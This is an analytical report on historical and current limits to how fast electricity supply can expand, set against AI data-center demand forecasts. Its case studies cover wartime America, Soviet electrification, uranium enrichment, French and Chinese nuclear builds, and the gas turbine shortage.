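Qin and Shearer estimate that grid operators turned away 360 TWh of wind and solar power in the first half of 2026, more than the 258 TWh increase in demand. Some of it was available at the wrong time or in the wrong province, so it couldn't all have replaced coal. But with this much electricity going unused, the number of power stations China can build clearly isn't limiting its supply.

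Approvals of new coal plants have fallen sharply. Provinces permitted 45 GW in 2025, the least since 2021, according to The Business Times' *China sees record coal plant bids even as usage declines*. They permitted only 8.6 GW in the first half of 2026. Developers still want to build, and they proposed a record 161 GW in 2025. The likely causes of the fall are tighter central government policy and the shrinking market for coal power. There is no sign that China has run short of turbines, workers or money.

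If all of China's existing coal plants ran 80% of the time, they would generate about 2,900 TWh a year more than coal plants did in 2025, equal to over a quarter of the national electricity supply. They would also burn roughly 50% more coal. China's coal production and imports together fell by 1.4% in the first half of 2026, so mines, ports and railways would have to expand very quickly, and China could run short of coal long before it ran short of power stations.

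### How far these records work as a limit

If the world repeated its 1950s growth rate today, it would add about 2,900 TWh in the first year, more than three times what it added in 2025, and would double its electricity supply in eight years. Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2028 to 2030 needs growth of about 5% a year if the new plants are spread across the world, which is slower than in the 1950s. Binder's first doubling needs 19% a year, about twice the 1950s rate. Only electricity systems smaller than a modern city's have sustained 19% for long.

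Growth rates of 9% or 12% don't establish the most that builders could manage. Fuel prices and slowing demand explain most of the slowdowns since 1973, and China kept adding plants after the need for them had faded. But these cases don't show that 20% was possible. American utilities in the 1950s had no reason to try it, and nobody knows which supplier would have reached its capacity first if they had.

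China's response to its blackouts is better evidence of how long new capacity takes to arrive than of how fast capacity can grow at most. Even with a willing government, quick approvals and enough equipment, most of the new capacity arrived about three years after the blackouts.

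## Electric power in wartime and under state mobilization

A government at war can tell factories what to make, ration copper and decide who gets electricity. But the American experience in the Second World War gives little support to the idea that a country could expand its power supply far faster than any has in peacetime by treating AI as a war effort. Electricity use rose by 11.7% a year from 1939 to 1944, compared with 9.9% from 1946 to 1951, but utilities built new plants more slowly during the war than after it. The early Soviet five-year plans and the American uranium program of the 1950s support the idea better.

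### American power supply from 1939 to 1945

The figures below come from the U.S. Census Bureau and include the power that factories generated for themselves.

| Year | Total use | Growth on previous year | Industry | Households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 162.9 TWh | 13.6% | 78.6 TWh | 21.4 TWh |
| 1940 | 181.7 TWh | 11.5% | 92.4 TWh | 24.1 TWh |
| 1941 | 210.4 TWh | 15.8% | 113.9 TWh | 26.6 TWh |
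| 1942 | 235.5 TWh | 11.9% | 133.9 TWh | 29.2 TWh |
| 1943 | 270.2 TWh | 14.8% | 155.7 TWh | 31.3 TWh |
| 1944 | 283.7 TWh | 5.0% | 156.4 TWh | 34.6 TWh |
| 1945 | 275.0 TWh | −3.1% | 146.3 TWh | 37.7 TWh |

The fastest growth in this period came in 1941, when the country was rearming but had not yet entered the war. Electricity use had grown almost as fast in some peacetime years, such as 1936 (14.4%), and slightly faster in 1923 (16.7%), as the economy recovered from a slump. Industry took about two thirds of the wartime increase, but households also used 62% more in 1944 than in 1939, so the war factories' power did not come from cutting household use.

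Industrial production grew much faster than the power supply. Carter's *Index of industrial production* shows that total industrial output more than doubled between 1939 and 1944, while the output of electric and gas utilities rose by 63%. Utility output rose by 67% from 1946 to 1951, without a war economy directing it.

Most of the extra electricity came from running plants harder. The War Production Board, which allocated materials and factory space, reported in *War Production in 1944* that generation reached 231 TWh that year, slightly more than 100 TWh above 1939. (This is lower than the Census total, apparently because it leaves out factories' own power stations.) Utility capacity grew by about a quarter over the same period, from about 39 GW to about 49 GW. If plants had kept running at their 1939 rate, the added 10 GW would have supplied only about a third of the increase. The rest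 came from raising the average capacity factor from about 38% to 54%.

In the Southwest (California, Arizona and Nevada), for example, electricity sales nearly doubled from 1939 to 1944 with only 25% more capacity, according to Kroneberg (1945), a utility engineer. Utilities build enough plant to meet the highest demand of the year, so much of it normally stands idle at night and in the milder seasons. War factories used power during many of those hours. The utilities also agreed to run their plants as a single system, so one company's spare capacity could cover another's peak. Year-round daylight saving time, known as "war time", cut peak demand by an estimated 10% because people needed lights for less of the evening rush. This may have avoided the need for 250 MW of new plant in the Southwest alone.

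The country could not keep running its plants this hard indefinitely. The usual summer lull in demand disappeared, so utilities lost their time for maintenance. In 1944 the War Production Board authorized new plants for 1945 and 1946, mainly so that utilities could take overloaded equipment out of service and repair it.

A similar effort today would provide only a one-time gain. The American system averages about 520 GW from nearly 1,300 GW of capacity, a capacity factor of around 40%. Raising that to 54% would increase supply by about a third, which is less than two years of growth at the pace of Binder's first doubling. The actual gain would be smaller, because weather limits the output of solar panels and wind turbines.

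### The federal dams and aluminum

Early in the US mobilization, in 1941, electric power and aluminum were both running short, according to EBSCO's *United States Begins Mobilization for World War II*. The shortages were closely related because smelters make aluminum by passing a large electric current through dissolved ore, and each ton of aluminum took 20,000 kWh.

Federal dams helped with both. The government created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public power and flood control agency, in 1933, and started the Bonneville and Grand Coulee dams on the Columbia River in the same decade. Carter and Chambers's *Dams and hydroelectric power plants owned by the federal government* lists twelve TVA dams completed from 1940 to 1944, and then none until 1948. It dates Grand Coulee to 1941 and gives its capacity as 6,809 MW, but that figure includes later enlargements, and the dam had only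 a small fraction of that capacity during the war.

The war sped up some of these projects. TVA built Douglas Dam in Tennessee in little more than a year, starting in early 1942. But most of the big sites were ready for wartime use because the government had begun work on them during the Depression, when it wanted jobs and cheap rural power. Federal plants still accounted for less than 7% of utility generation at the end of 1941, so the dams were more important to the smelters built near them than to the national power supply.

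Smelting and refining metals used 17.6 TWh in 1939 and 45.0 TWh in 1943, according to the U.S. Census Bureau, a rise that made up a quarter of the national increase. Aluminum probably accounted for the largest part of that rise. Making a million tons of it, slightly more than American smelters produced at their wartime peak, would have taken 20 TWh, or about 7% of the country's electricity. Once the military had enough aluminum, the government cut production sharply, which freed a substantial amount of power for other essential uses.

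### Power plants against weapons

Power stations competed for materials and manufacturing capacity with the weapons they were supposed to help produce. Generators and transmission lines needed copper, and the heavy industry that made steam turbines for utilities also had to supply the navy. In 1942 the War Production Board and the southwestern utilities agreed to postpone 715 MW of plants already scheduled for construction, even though the region expected about 1,000 MW of new war load. Kroneberg reports that the utilities carried that load with 550 MW of new capacity.

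Late in 1942 the government even requisitioned two working 42.5 MW units from a power station in Long Beach and shipped them to an ally that had lost a large power development and could not wait for new machines. Kroneberg doesn't name the country, but it may well have been the Soviet Union, whose army had blown up its own Dnieper dam during the German advance. Southern California Edison had a replacement running about ten months after the government claimed the first turbine, partly by adapting an 80 MW machine already in production for a Midwestern utility whose expansion had just been canceled.

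Engineers also got more out of the equipment they had. Fans raised the capacity of existing transformers by 25% to 33%, though voltage control became somewhat worse. Crews moved underused transformers to places that needed them, and built substations out of lumber to save steel. They began replacing copper wire with iron, which has about ten times the resistance, but the copper shortage eased before they had done much of it.

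These measures worked well enough that the country had no important shortage of electricity in 1944, according to *War Production in 1944*. Equipment for connecting customers did run short, such as meters, small transformers, poles and copper wire. American generating capacity grew slowly during the war because the government judged that the country had enough power stations and put the copper and turbines to other uses. The slow growth is therefore little evidence of how fast the country could have built them.

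### Soviet electrification

The Soviet Union made electrification a central aim of state policy in peacetime. In December 1920 Lenin's government adopted a plan drawn up by GOELRO, the State Commission for the Electrification of Russia. The plan called for thirty regional power stations with a total capacity of 1.75 GW over ten to fifteen years, and for national output of 8.8 TWh a year. By official figures the country passed that output in 1931, near the early end of the schedule. Some of the growth was recovery, since generation had fallen from about 2 TWh in 1913 to about 0.5 TWh after the revolution and civil war.

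The five-year plans that followed were far more ambitious. The first aimed for 22 TWh by 1932–33, but the country generated only about 13.5 TWh in 1932, when the government declared the plan complete nine months early. The second aimed for 38 TWh in 1937, and the country generated about 36 TWh.

Soviet generation grew very fast even when it missed its targets, rising from about 5 TWh in 1928 to 36 TWh in 1937, or by nearly 25% a year. American electricity use had grown by 15.3% a year from a similar starting point in 1902, and South Korea's generation by 15.0% a year from a slightly larger one in 1970. State direction probably accounts for part of the difference. The Soviet government held down consumption to pay for heavy industry, and it bought foreign machinery partly by exporting grain during a famine. Foreign suppliers also helped, including the American companies that provided turbines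 and generators for the Dnieper dam.

By the 1950s the Soviet advantage had almost disappeared. In the following decade, Soviet generation grew only slightly faster than generation in Japan, a market economy that started from a similar base.

Soviet electricity figures are more trustworthy than most Soviet economic statistics. Officials could make industrial growth look faster by choosing favorable prices for new products, but a kilowatt-hour is the same in every year, and power stations meter what they send out. Western economists who rejected the official growth rates for national income generally still used the official figures for physical output, including electricity. Local managers had a motive to exaggerate, so small differences between a target and a result may not mean much. But it is very unlikely that output really grew by only 15% a year, the American and South Korean rate, because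 officials would then have had to report the correct figure for 1928 and about twice the true output for 1937.

### Uranium enrichment in the 1950s

The closest precedent for a national effort to power AI is probably the American nuclear weapons program, which needed enormous amounts of electricity at a few sites. The program used gaseous diffusion to separate uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs and most reactors, from the slightly heavier uranium-238. Plants pumped uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules passed through slightly faster. Each barrier enriched the gas so little that a plant needed thousands of them in sequence, with electric compressors running day and night.

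The nuclear industry used 14.7 TWh of electricity in 1953, most of it for enrichment, and its use quadrupled by 1956, when it peaked at 8.8% of the national total, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. The average increase from 1950 to 1956, 9.5 TWh a year, equaled 2.4% of the country's 1950 supply. By the same measure, AI data centers would add up to 1.7% a year in the EPRI forecast and 2.6% in the longest CSIS boom scenario. The United States has therefore already supplied a strategic industry whose demand grew about as fast, relative to total supply, as AI's is forecast to grow this decade.

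The best-documented part of this expansion is the power supply for the enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. Time reported in 1952 that the plant would need more electricity than New York City used, and that supplying it seemed too big a job for private industry. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program, asked 15 private utilities to take it on together. They formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) on October 1, 1952, and its power agreement with the government, OVEC (1952), is dated October 15. The utilities put up $20 million to start construction, and work began before they had raised the other $420 million they sought by selling bonds and notes.

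OVEC built two coal-fired power stations on the Ohio River, the largest that private industry had ever built:

| | Kyger Creek, Ohio | Clifty Creek, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1,086 MW | 1,303 MW |
| Units | Five | Six |
| Power agreement | October 1952 | October 1952 |
| Start of operation | February 1955 | 1955 |
| Last unit | 1955 | 1956 |

Global Energy Monitor's *Indiana-Kentucky Electric Corporation* gives the capacities, and GridInfo's *Kyger Creek* gives the February date. The first unit started about 28 months after the agreement, and all eleven were running within about four years. Those 28 months are close to the roughly two years that a Chinese coal plant now spends under construction, although they are counted from the contract. OVEC saved time by ordering nearly identical units, and it had a customer that was certain to buy the power and a government that badly wanted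 it.

At full power the two stations would have generated about 21 TWh a year, a third of what the nuclear industry used in 1956. The older enrichment plants in Tennessee and Kentucky got their power from other sources, including coal plants that TVA built in the same years.

National electricity use grew by 8.1% a year from 1947 to 1950. Excluding enrichment, it kept growing at about that rate from 1950 to 1956, while total use grew by 9.7% a year, so enrichment seems to have raised total growth by about one and a half percentage points a year. Over the four years before the Census Bureau changed its method in 1955, the difference was about one point.

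By 1970 the nuclear industry's electricity use had fallen to 19.7 TWh, a third of its peak, and the rest of the country had grown enough to use the power the industry no longer needed. Kyger Creek continued to supply the Portsmouth site until the agreement ended in 2003, according to OVEC.

### Whether mobilization raised the build rate

During the Second World War, American mobilization mainly changed how hard power stations ran and who got the extra output. Utilities added about 2 GW of capacity a year from 1939 to 1944 and nearly 4 GW a year in the five years after the war, once they no longer had to compete with the military for turbines and copper. A war effort that needs ships, aircraft or missiles as well as electricity could easily slow power station construction again.

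Mobilization raised the build rate when electricity was the goal. The Soviet Union expanded power generation faster in the 1930s than market economies did from a similar starting size, and the American uranium program added new plants to an industry that was already growing quickly. A government that put power for AI above everything else would be in a similar position, able to defer other construction and to guarantee demand for decades, as the Atomic Energy Commission did for OVEC.

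The size of these effects is much less encouraging for the fastest AI scenarios. Uranium enrichment added one to two percentage points to American electricity growth, while Binder's first doubling would require growth of 19% a year, about 16 points more than in 2025. The Soviet Union exceeded 19% for nine years, but its power system in 1937 was less than a hundredth the size of the American one today, and it could buy abroad what its own factories could not yet make.

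## The French nuclear programme and other fast nuclear build-outs

France has come closer than any other large market economy to a peacetime mobilization for electricity. It connected about 50 GW of reactors between 1980 and 1990, and nuclear power's share of its electricity grew from roughly a quarter to three quarters. In *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, Grubler (2009) calls the programme the most successful expansion of a complex, capital-intensive technology in the recent history of industrialized countries. France kept ordering reactors after demand had stopped justifying them, so its record is better evidence of how fast builders can work than most build-outs whose pace was set by demand.

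### From the choice of a reactor to the Messmer plan

By 1969 France had spent about $20 billion (in 2008 dollars) on civilian nuclear research but had only 1.2 GW of commercial reactors, which used a French gas-cooled design. In 1970 the state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), won a long dispute with the state's atomic research agency and switched to a pressurized water reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse.

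French engineers already had experience with this type of reactor. A lecture, *nuclear power history france and climate change*, dates the first one in France, a 200 MW plant at Chooz, to 1967. Two years later EDF joined a 900 MW project at Tihange in Belgium, for which the French manufacturer Framatome based the reactor section on an American plant. EDF then ordered six similar reactors for Fessenheim and Bugey.

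France met 70% of its energy needs with imported oil when the 1973 oil crisis struck, according to Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité*. In March 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that France would order about 13 GW of reactors within two years. Grubler counts six reactors ordered in 1974, while Works in Progress counts 16, totalling 14.4 GW. The larger count is closer to Messmer's target and may include reactors that EDF reserved in a block contract and started later.

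France also needed factories to make reactor components. A reactor's pressure vessel is a thick steel shell made from very large forgings that few workshops can produce. Framatome had opened two large component plants by 1975. Mergers left one main supplier for each part of the programme: Framatome for reactors, Alsthom for turbines and generators, and COGEMA for fuel. EDF could then order five or six reactors a year.

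### The peak years

The table shows when the pressurized water reactors first supplied the grid. The capacities are the number of reactors multiplied by the average gross size of each series, as given in Grubler's *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (2012).

| Year | Reactors connected | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1979 | 2 each year | 1.9 GW each year |
| 1980 | 7 | 6.6 GW |
| 1981 | 8 | 7.6 GW |
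| 1982 | 2 | 1.9 GW |
| 1983 | 4 | 3.8 GW |
| 1984 | 6 | 6.6 GW |
| 1985 | 4 | 5.1 GW |
| 1986 | 5 | 6.5 GW |
| 1987 | 4 | 5.1 GW |
| 1988 | 2 | 2.7 GW |
| 1989 | 0 | 0 GW |
| 1990 | 3 | 4.1 GW |

France's nuclear output rose from about 61 TWh in 1980 to 105 TWh in 1981. That one-year increase equaled 17% of the previous year's total electricity supply, or about 800 kWh per person. It was this large partly because 15 reactors had opened in two years, whereas only six opened in the next two. Over the five years to 1985, nuclear output grew by an average of 33 TWh a year, or 11% of total supply, slightly above the 9.8% that Vinichenko and colleagues get from a fitted curve.

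France's total electricity supply grew much more slowly than its nuclear output, because many of the reactors replaced oil and coal plants. Total supply rose from about 260 TWh in 1980 to 420 TWh in 1990, or 5% a year. No large country has used reactors to expand its total electricity supply by 10% a year.

A few smaller countries added nuclear output about as fast as France, relative to their supply. The figures below are approximate and, except for China's, cover the five years of fastest growth. The shares are relative to average total supply over the period.

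| Country and period | Nuclear output added per year | Share of total supply | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1982–1987 | 7 TWh | 12% | 175 kWh |
| France, 1980–1985 | 33 TWh | 11% | 590 kWh |
| Belgium, 1981–1986 | 5 TWh | 10% | 540 kWh |
| Sweden, 1980–1985 | 6 TWh | 5.5% | 770 kWh |
| United States, 1983–1988 | 47 TWh | 1.9% | 195 kWh |
| China, 2025 | 34 TWh | 0.3% | 24 kWh |

South Korea comes first by share of supply, but its power system was about a fifth the size of France's, and it bought its reactors from American and Canadian companies. Sweden comes first per person because Swedes already used a lot of electricity. The United States added the most energy, but that barely reached 2% of its supply.

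The United States would need another 445 TWh to add 9.8% of its present supply in a year. Reactors worldwide ran at an average capacity factor of 83.7% in 2025, according to World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). At that capacity factor, the country would have to connect about 60 GW of reactors every year, roughly twice what the world connected in its best years in the mid-1980s.

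### How long reactors take to build

These times run from the start of construction to the first supply of power to the grid.

| Reactor or group | Construction time |
|---|---|
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan | 39 months |
| Zhangzhou 2, China | 62 months |
| First French series (six reactors) | 63 months |
| Changjiang 3, China | about 64 months |
| Tianwan 7, China | about 65 months |
| French average | 76 months |
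| US average | 108 months |
| Last French series (four reactors) | 126 months |
| Rajasthan 7, India | 163 months |

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 was the world's first advanced boiling water reactor. Its builders started work in November 1992 and connected it to the grid in January 1996, and a second unit at the same site took about 41 months. General Electric, Hitachi and Toshiba had been working on the design since the late 1970s. Inzonex, a much weaker source that covers only 16 Japanese reactors, gives an average construction time of 4.1 years, so fast construction in Japan was probably not confined to one site.

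French builders finished 76% of their reactors within seven years, compared with fewer than 35% in the United States. According to *Invention & Technology*, American utilities ordered many different designs, and each utility used its own construction firm and engineers. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* notes that delays increased sharply after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when about a third of the American fleet was still under construction.

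EDF managed construction itself, with thousands of its own engineers, and ordered nearly identical reactors in bulk. Marcel Boiteux, who ran the company, recalled that when engineers found an improvement, EDF filed it for the next series, "but right now, we change nothing." Safety rules were also stable. I'MTech's *A New Nuclear Plan for France?* reports widespread opposition to the programme, but Grubler finds that the public never decisively influenced it.

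### Why France stopped

French planners greatly overestimated how much electricity the country would use. In 1973 the official nuclear commission forecast demand of 400 TWh in 1985 and 750 TWh in 2000. The actual figures were about 300 and 430. EDF kept ordering five or six reactors a year through the late 1970s even though the oil crises had slowed demand.

In 1982 and 1983 the government cut its planned orders from nine reactors to six. An internal review had found that the country needed no more reactors to meet demand, though a few orders would keep the industry alive. EDF then ordered about two reactors a year, but only two in total after 1986. It exported some of the surplus electricity, typically 77 TWh a year, and promoted electric heating, which builders installed in two thirds of new homes.

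Weak demand stopped the programme, but debt might have done so otherwise, since EDF owed nearly twice its annual revenue in the early 1980s. There is little sign that the factories or construction crews had reached their limit. Framatome had built its factories for a programme based on inflated demand forecasts, and nobody tested whether it could have supplied ten or fifteen reactors a year.

Construction slowed as orders fell. EDF spread out the remaining projects to preserve jobs and skills, which probably made the projects take longer. It also standardized less, first replacing parts of the Westinghouse design with French ones and then adopting a wholly French reactor for the last series. That series took twice as long to build as the first, and costs per kilowatt rose.

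### China's current program

China's nuclear programme is the only one today comparable in capacity to France's at its peak. It has 37 reactors under construction, totalling 42 GW, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. Approved projects that have not started bring the total to 56 reactors, according to Global Times' *Phase III of Haiyang Nuclear Power Complex starts construction*.

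China's government approved six reactors in 2019, four in 2020, five in 2021, and ten each in 2022 and 2023, as World Nuclear News' *China approves 11 new reactors* reports. It approved 11 in 2024, ten in 2025 and eight in July 2026. That makes 49 since 2022, at about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion) each, according to Lin's (2026) *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion*.

Few of these have opened yet. China connected only one reactor in 2025 according to the World Nuclear Association, or two according to the World Nuclear Industry Status Report's *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* (2026). It connected five more between February and October 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database*. Those five total 5.5 GW, less than France connected in either 1980 or 1981. They would generate about 41 TWh a year, or 0.4% of China's electricity supply. If China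 eventually opened ten reactors a year, matching its recent approvals, each year's reactors would add about 0.8%.

China takes at least as long to build a reactor as France did in the 1970s, even though the industry has fifty more years of experience and China repeatedly builds a standard design. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because China's newer reactors are larger and have more safety systems. But China opens coal plants after little more than two years of construction, so a shortage of money, labor or general building skill is unlikely to explain why its reactors take five years.

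China has also missed its targets. It aimed for 58 GW of nuclear capacity by 2020 and 70 GW by 2025, but it stopped approving reactors for several years after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and suppliers fell behind after the pandemic, according to Al Bayan's *الصين*. The target for 2030 is 110 GW. China had 68.6 GW in November 2026, so to meet that target it would have to open nearly everything now under construction within about four years. Most reactors it starts now would not be finished in time.

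Construction began on 11 reactors worldwide in 2025, nine of them in China. The World Nuclear Association estimates that tripling nuclear capacity by 2050 would require about six times as many starts a year by the mid-2030s. Completing 66 reactors of 1 GW each year would add about 480 TWh of annual generation, or 1.5% of today's world electricity supply. That is about the same share as nuclear power added each year at its fastest in the 1980s.

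### Counting the years of preparation

France reached its peak seven years after Messmer's announcement and eleven years after it chose the Westinghouse design. From 1974 to 1990, its nuclear output grew by an average of 19 TWh a year, or about 6% of supply. This was a little over half the rate of the best five years.

A country with a weak nuclear industry may need much longer to get started. France is now an example, because it lost skills during a long period without new projects. EDF began building one reactor, Flamanville 3, in 2007 and connected it to the grid only in December 2024. President Emmanuel Macron announced a new program in February 2022, and the first of its six reactors should enter service from 2038, according to the World Nuclear Association's *France*. Although France already operates 57 reactors, the first new one would arrive at least sixteen years after the announcement.

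Preparing to build a reactor takes time in China too. Russia and China signed the agreement for Tianwan 7 in June 2018, construction began in May 2021, and the reactor supplied its first power in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Seventh unit at Tianwan site commissioned* (2026). At Taipingling, the government approved a third reactor in December 2023 and construction began 18 months later, according to World Nuclear News' *New Chinese reactors reach start-up milestones* (2026).

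Suppose a country approved a large series of reactors at the end of 2026, started building after 18 months and matched the 62 months of Zhangzhou 2. Its first reactor would supply power in the second half of 2033. If it matched Japan's 39 months instead, the date would be the second half of 2031. Both dates assume that the country already has a licensed design, suitable sites and factories with room for the orders. Apart from reactors already under construction, new nuclear projects therefore can't meet the demand in AI scenarios that need much more electricity before 2030, unless automation greatly shortens both preparation and building.

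## Gas turbines: the boom around 2000 and the shortage since 2024

Gas plants usually take two or three years to build, so they could supply power well before nuclear reactors approved at the same time. The United States added about 60 GW of gas capacity in 2002. Today a buyer may wait five years just for a large turbine, and the largest manufacturer has already sold more than half of its output for 2031.

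### How a gas turbine works and why its parts are hard to make

A gas turbine is essentially a jet engine that drives a generator. A compressor squeezes air, burners heat it with natural gas, and the hot gas pushes rows of blades that turn a shaft, or rotor. The compressor uses more than half of the turbine's power.

The exhaust is still at about 600°C, and a combined-cycle plant uses it to boil water for a separate steam turbine. Out of every 100 units of energy in the fuel, the gas turbine converts about 40 into electricity and the steam turbine about 20 more. The steam turbine therefore makes up about a third of the plant's capacity, and 100 GW of combined-cycle plants needs only about 67 GW of gas turbines. A simple-cycle plant has no steam turbine. It's cheaper and quicker to build but wastes more fuel, so utilities mostly run it when demand is high.

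Hotter gas makes the turbine more efficient. In the newest large machines, the gas reaches the first row of blades at around 1,600°C, well above the melting point of the blades' nickel alloy. The blades survive because air flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating protects the surface.

To make such a blade, a foundry molds wax around a ceramic core shaped like the channels, builds a ceramic shell around the wax, melts the wax out and pours in the alloy under vacuum. For the most demanding blades, it then draws the mold slowly out of the furnace so the metal solidifies as a single crystal, which resists stretching better than metal made of many grains. Finally, it dissolves the core and inspects the blade. A small flaw at any stage can turn the blade into scrap.

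The rotor is also hard to make. It can weigh more than 100 tons and turns 50 or 60 times a second, so a hidden crack in one of its disks could make it burst. Only a few companies can forge pieces that large to the required quality. Power Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030*, an interview with two EPRI specialists, identifies rotor forgings and the hottest blades as the main bottlenecks. Many forging companies already supply several turbine makers, so a maker that signs up another supplier may only be taking capacity from a rival. Manufacturers have shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades and fitted those parts on site later, so that the rest of the construction could go ahead.

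### The American boom, 1998 to 2004

In the 1990s the United States opened its wholesale electricity markets to independent power companies. Gas was cheap, combined-cycle plants had become very efficient, and in June 1998 wholesale prices in the Midwest briefly reached thousands of dollars per megawatt-hour. California's electricity shortages in 2000 and 2001 gave developers another reason to build.

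The table gives approximate national totals from the Energy Information Administration. They are net of closures and include the steam turbines in combined-cycle plants.

| Year | Gas-fired capacity at year-end | Increase in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 180 GW | 4 GW |
| 1999 | 195 GW | 15 GW |
| 2000 | 220 GW | 25 GW |
| 2001 | 253 GW | 33 GW |
| 2002 | 313 GW | 60 GW |
| 2003 | 355 GW | 42 GW |
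| 2004 | 371 GW | 16 GW |

If the 60 GW added in 2002 had run at an 80% capacity factor, it would have generated 420 TWh a year, slightly more than a tenth of the country's electricity at the time. That share is close to France's nuclear record of 9.8%, in a system more than ten times larger and without a government mobilization. The plants never generated nearly that much. Many were simple-cycle plants for peak demand, and drillers could hardly have supplied enough gas to run them all year. From 2000 to 2004, gas-fired capacity grew by about 150 GW, but gas-fired generation rose by only about 110 TWh, a tenth of what the new capacity could have produced at an 80% capacity factor.

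General Electric (GE) dominated the market and shipped roughly 300 large gas turbines a year at the peak. At an average of about 150 MW each, that is about 45 GW a year.

Developers reserved production slots for turbines, often before they had a site or a permit. Calpine, a Californian power company that planned to own 70 GW of plants by 2005, had orders or options for about 200 turbines. An early slot could be worth more than its holder had paid, so power companies and brokers resold slots to developers who were in a hurry. This made order books a poor guide to demand, because some buyers only wanted to resell their turbines at a profit.

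The energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and lenders cut back across the whole sector. Wholesale power prices fell as new plants opened, while gas became more expensive. Developers canceled orders, often paying large fees, and brokers offered unused turbines at a discount. GE's shipments roughly halved in 2003. Calpine went bankrupt in 2005.

The market never fully recovered, and manufacturers shrank for much of the next fifteen years. Siemens closed its gas turbine factory in Hamilton, Ontario, in 2011 and moved the work to North Carolina. GE bought the power business of its French rival Alstom in 2015, just before orders fell again, and later wrote off about $22 billion, mostly because of that purchase. In late 2017 GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business, and Siemens announced about 6,900, also mostly in power. Siemens explained that the world was likely to buy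 only about 110 large gas turbines a year, while manufacturers could make about 400.

Today's executives worked through that slump. Scott Strazik joined GE in 2000, later led its gas turbine division, and now runs GE Vernova, which took over GE's power business in 2024 (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026, *The CEO behind GE Vernova’s $200B power surge*). Christian Bruch, who runs Siemens Energy, said in November 2026 that he wanted to use the company's good fortune in growing steadily to avoid restructuring (Rhein-Zeitung, *4,1 Milliarden*). The finance chief of Mitsubishi, the third large manufacturer, said that doubling production capacity did not mean the company was immediately seeking twice as many orders.

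### Orders and output since 2024

Customers worldwide ordered 846 gas turbines totaling 100 GW in 2025, up from 399 turbines totaling 58 GW in 2024. The Vanguard USA takes these figures from a column by EPRI's Bobby Noble. It also cites a similar total, 103 GW, from a report on a workshop that Oak Ridge National Laboratory held with manufacturers in spring 2026. The average turbine size in Noble's count fell from 146 MW to 119 MW. Data centers probably explain some of the drop, since they tend to buy turbines of 30 to 100 MW.

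Workshop participants attributed the surge to AI data centers, the electrification of industry and the retirement of old power plants. Many turbines from the previous boom now need major overhauls, which adds to the pressure on suppliers because the same companies make parts for overhauls and for new machines.

GE Vernova reports both firm orders, which are contracts for turbines, and slot reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule for customers who have not yet signed such a contract. In the autumn of 2025 it had 29 GW of firm orders and 33 GW of reservations, according to Utility Dive's *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows* (2025). By the middle of 2026 it had 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Reservations still made up more than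 half of the total, although customers converted 10 GW of them into firm orders in the second quarter. The total reached 122 GW at the end of September, and GE Vernova (2026) expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year.

The figures for the other two companies come from *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026). They do not separate firm orders from reservations.

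| | GE Vernova | Siemens Energy | Mitsubishi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm orders, mid-2026 | 53 GW | 69 GW, not split | 32 to 35 GW, not split |
| Slot reservations, mid-2026 | 63 GW | not split | not split |
| Yearly output | 20 GW, planned from the third quarter of 2026 | 15 to 16 GW | no GW figure |
| Delivery | More than half of 2031 sold | Wait of about three years | no date |
| Expansion | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 | 15 more medium-sized turbines, after adding about 30 | Twice the 2024 capacity |

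GE Vernova's 20 GW is a production rate, not a year's deliveries. It shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to 12 GW a year, although shipments vary a lot between quarters. Siemens Energy shipped 6 GW in the same three months.

GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*. Noble reported an increase from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, presumably for a complete plant rather than the turbine alone.

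### Dividing the backlog by yearly output

A rough way to measure the shortage is to ask how long a manufacturer would need to build everything its customers have already ordered or reserved. For GE Vernova at the end of September 2026, before and after the planned expansion:

122 GW ÷ 20 GW per year = 6.1 years

122 GW ÷ 30 GW per year = 4.1 years

Firm orders alone were much smaller, at 53 GW in the middle of the year, and would take 2.7 years to fill at the present rate or 1.8 years at the higher one.

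Output will rise to 30 GW a year gradually, so the expansion will save less than two years. Suppose the company makes 5 GW in the last quarter of 2026, 20 GW in 2027, 24 GW in 2028, 27 GW in 2029 and 30 GW in 2030, for a total of 106 GW. It would finish the remaining 16 GW around July 2031, compared with late 2032 if it never expanded. The July date fits Strazik's statement that the company has sold more than half of its 2031 output.

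New orders are arriving faster than the expanded factories could fill them. GE Vernova signed agreements for 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026, a pace of about 70 GW a year. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a turbine at almost five years in 2025, up from about two in 2021, and expects it to start falling by 2027 as new factory capacity opens. For GE Vernova's customers, the wait probably wouldn't fall unless orders also dropped substantially.

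A particular buyer's wait may differ from the calculated one. Siemens Energy's 69 GW would take about four and a half years to build at its present output, but the company says the wait is about three years. Some customers reserve turbines for projects that will not be ready for years, which may leave earlier dates open. Smaller turbines also generally arrive sooner than large ones.

### A technical ceiling or a lack of trust in demand

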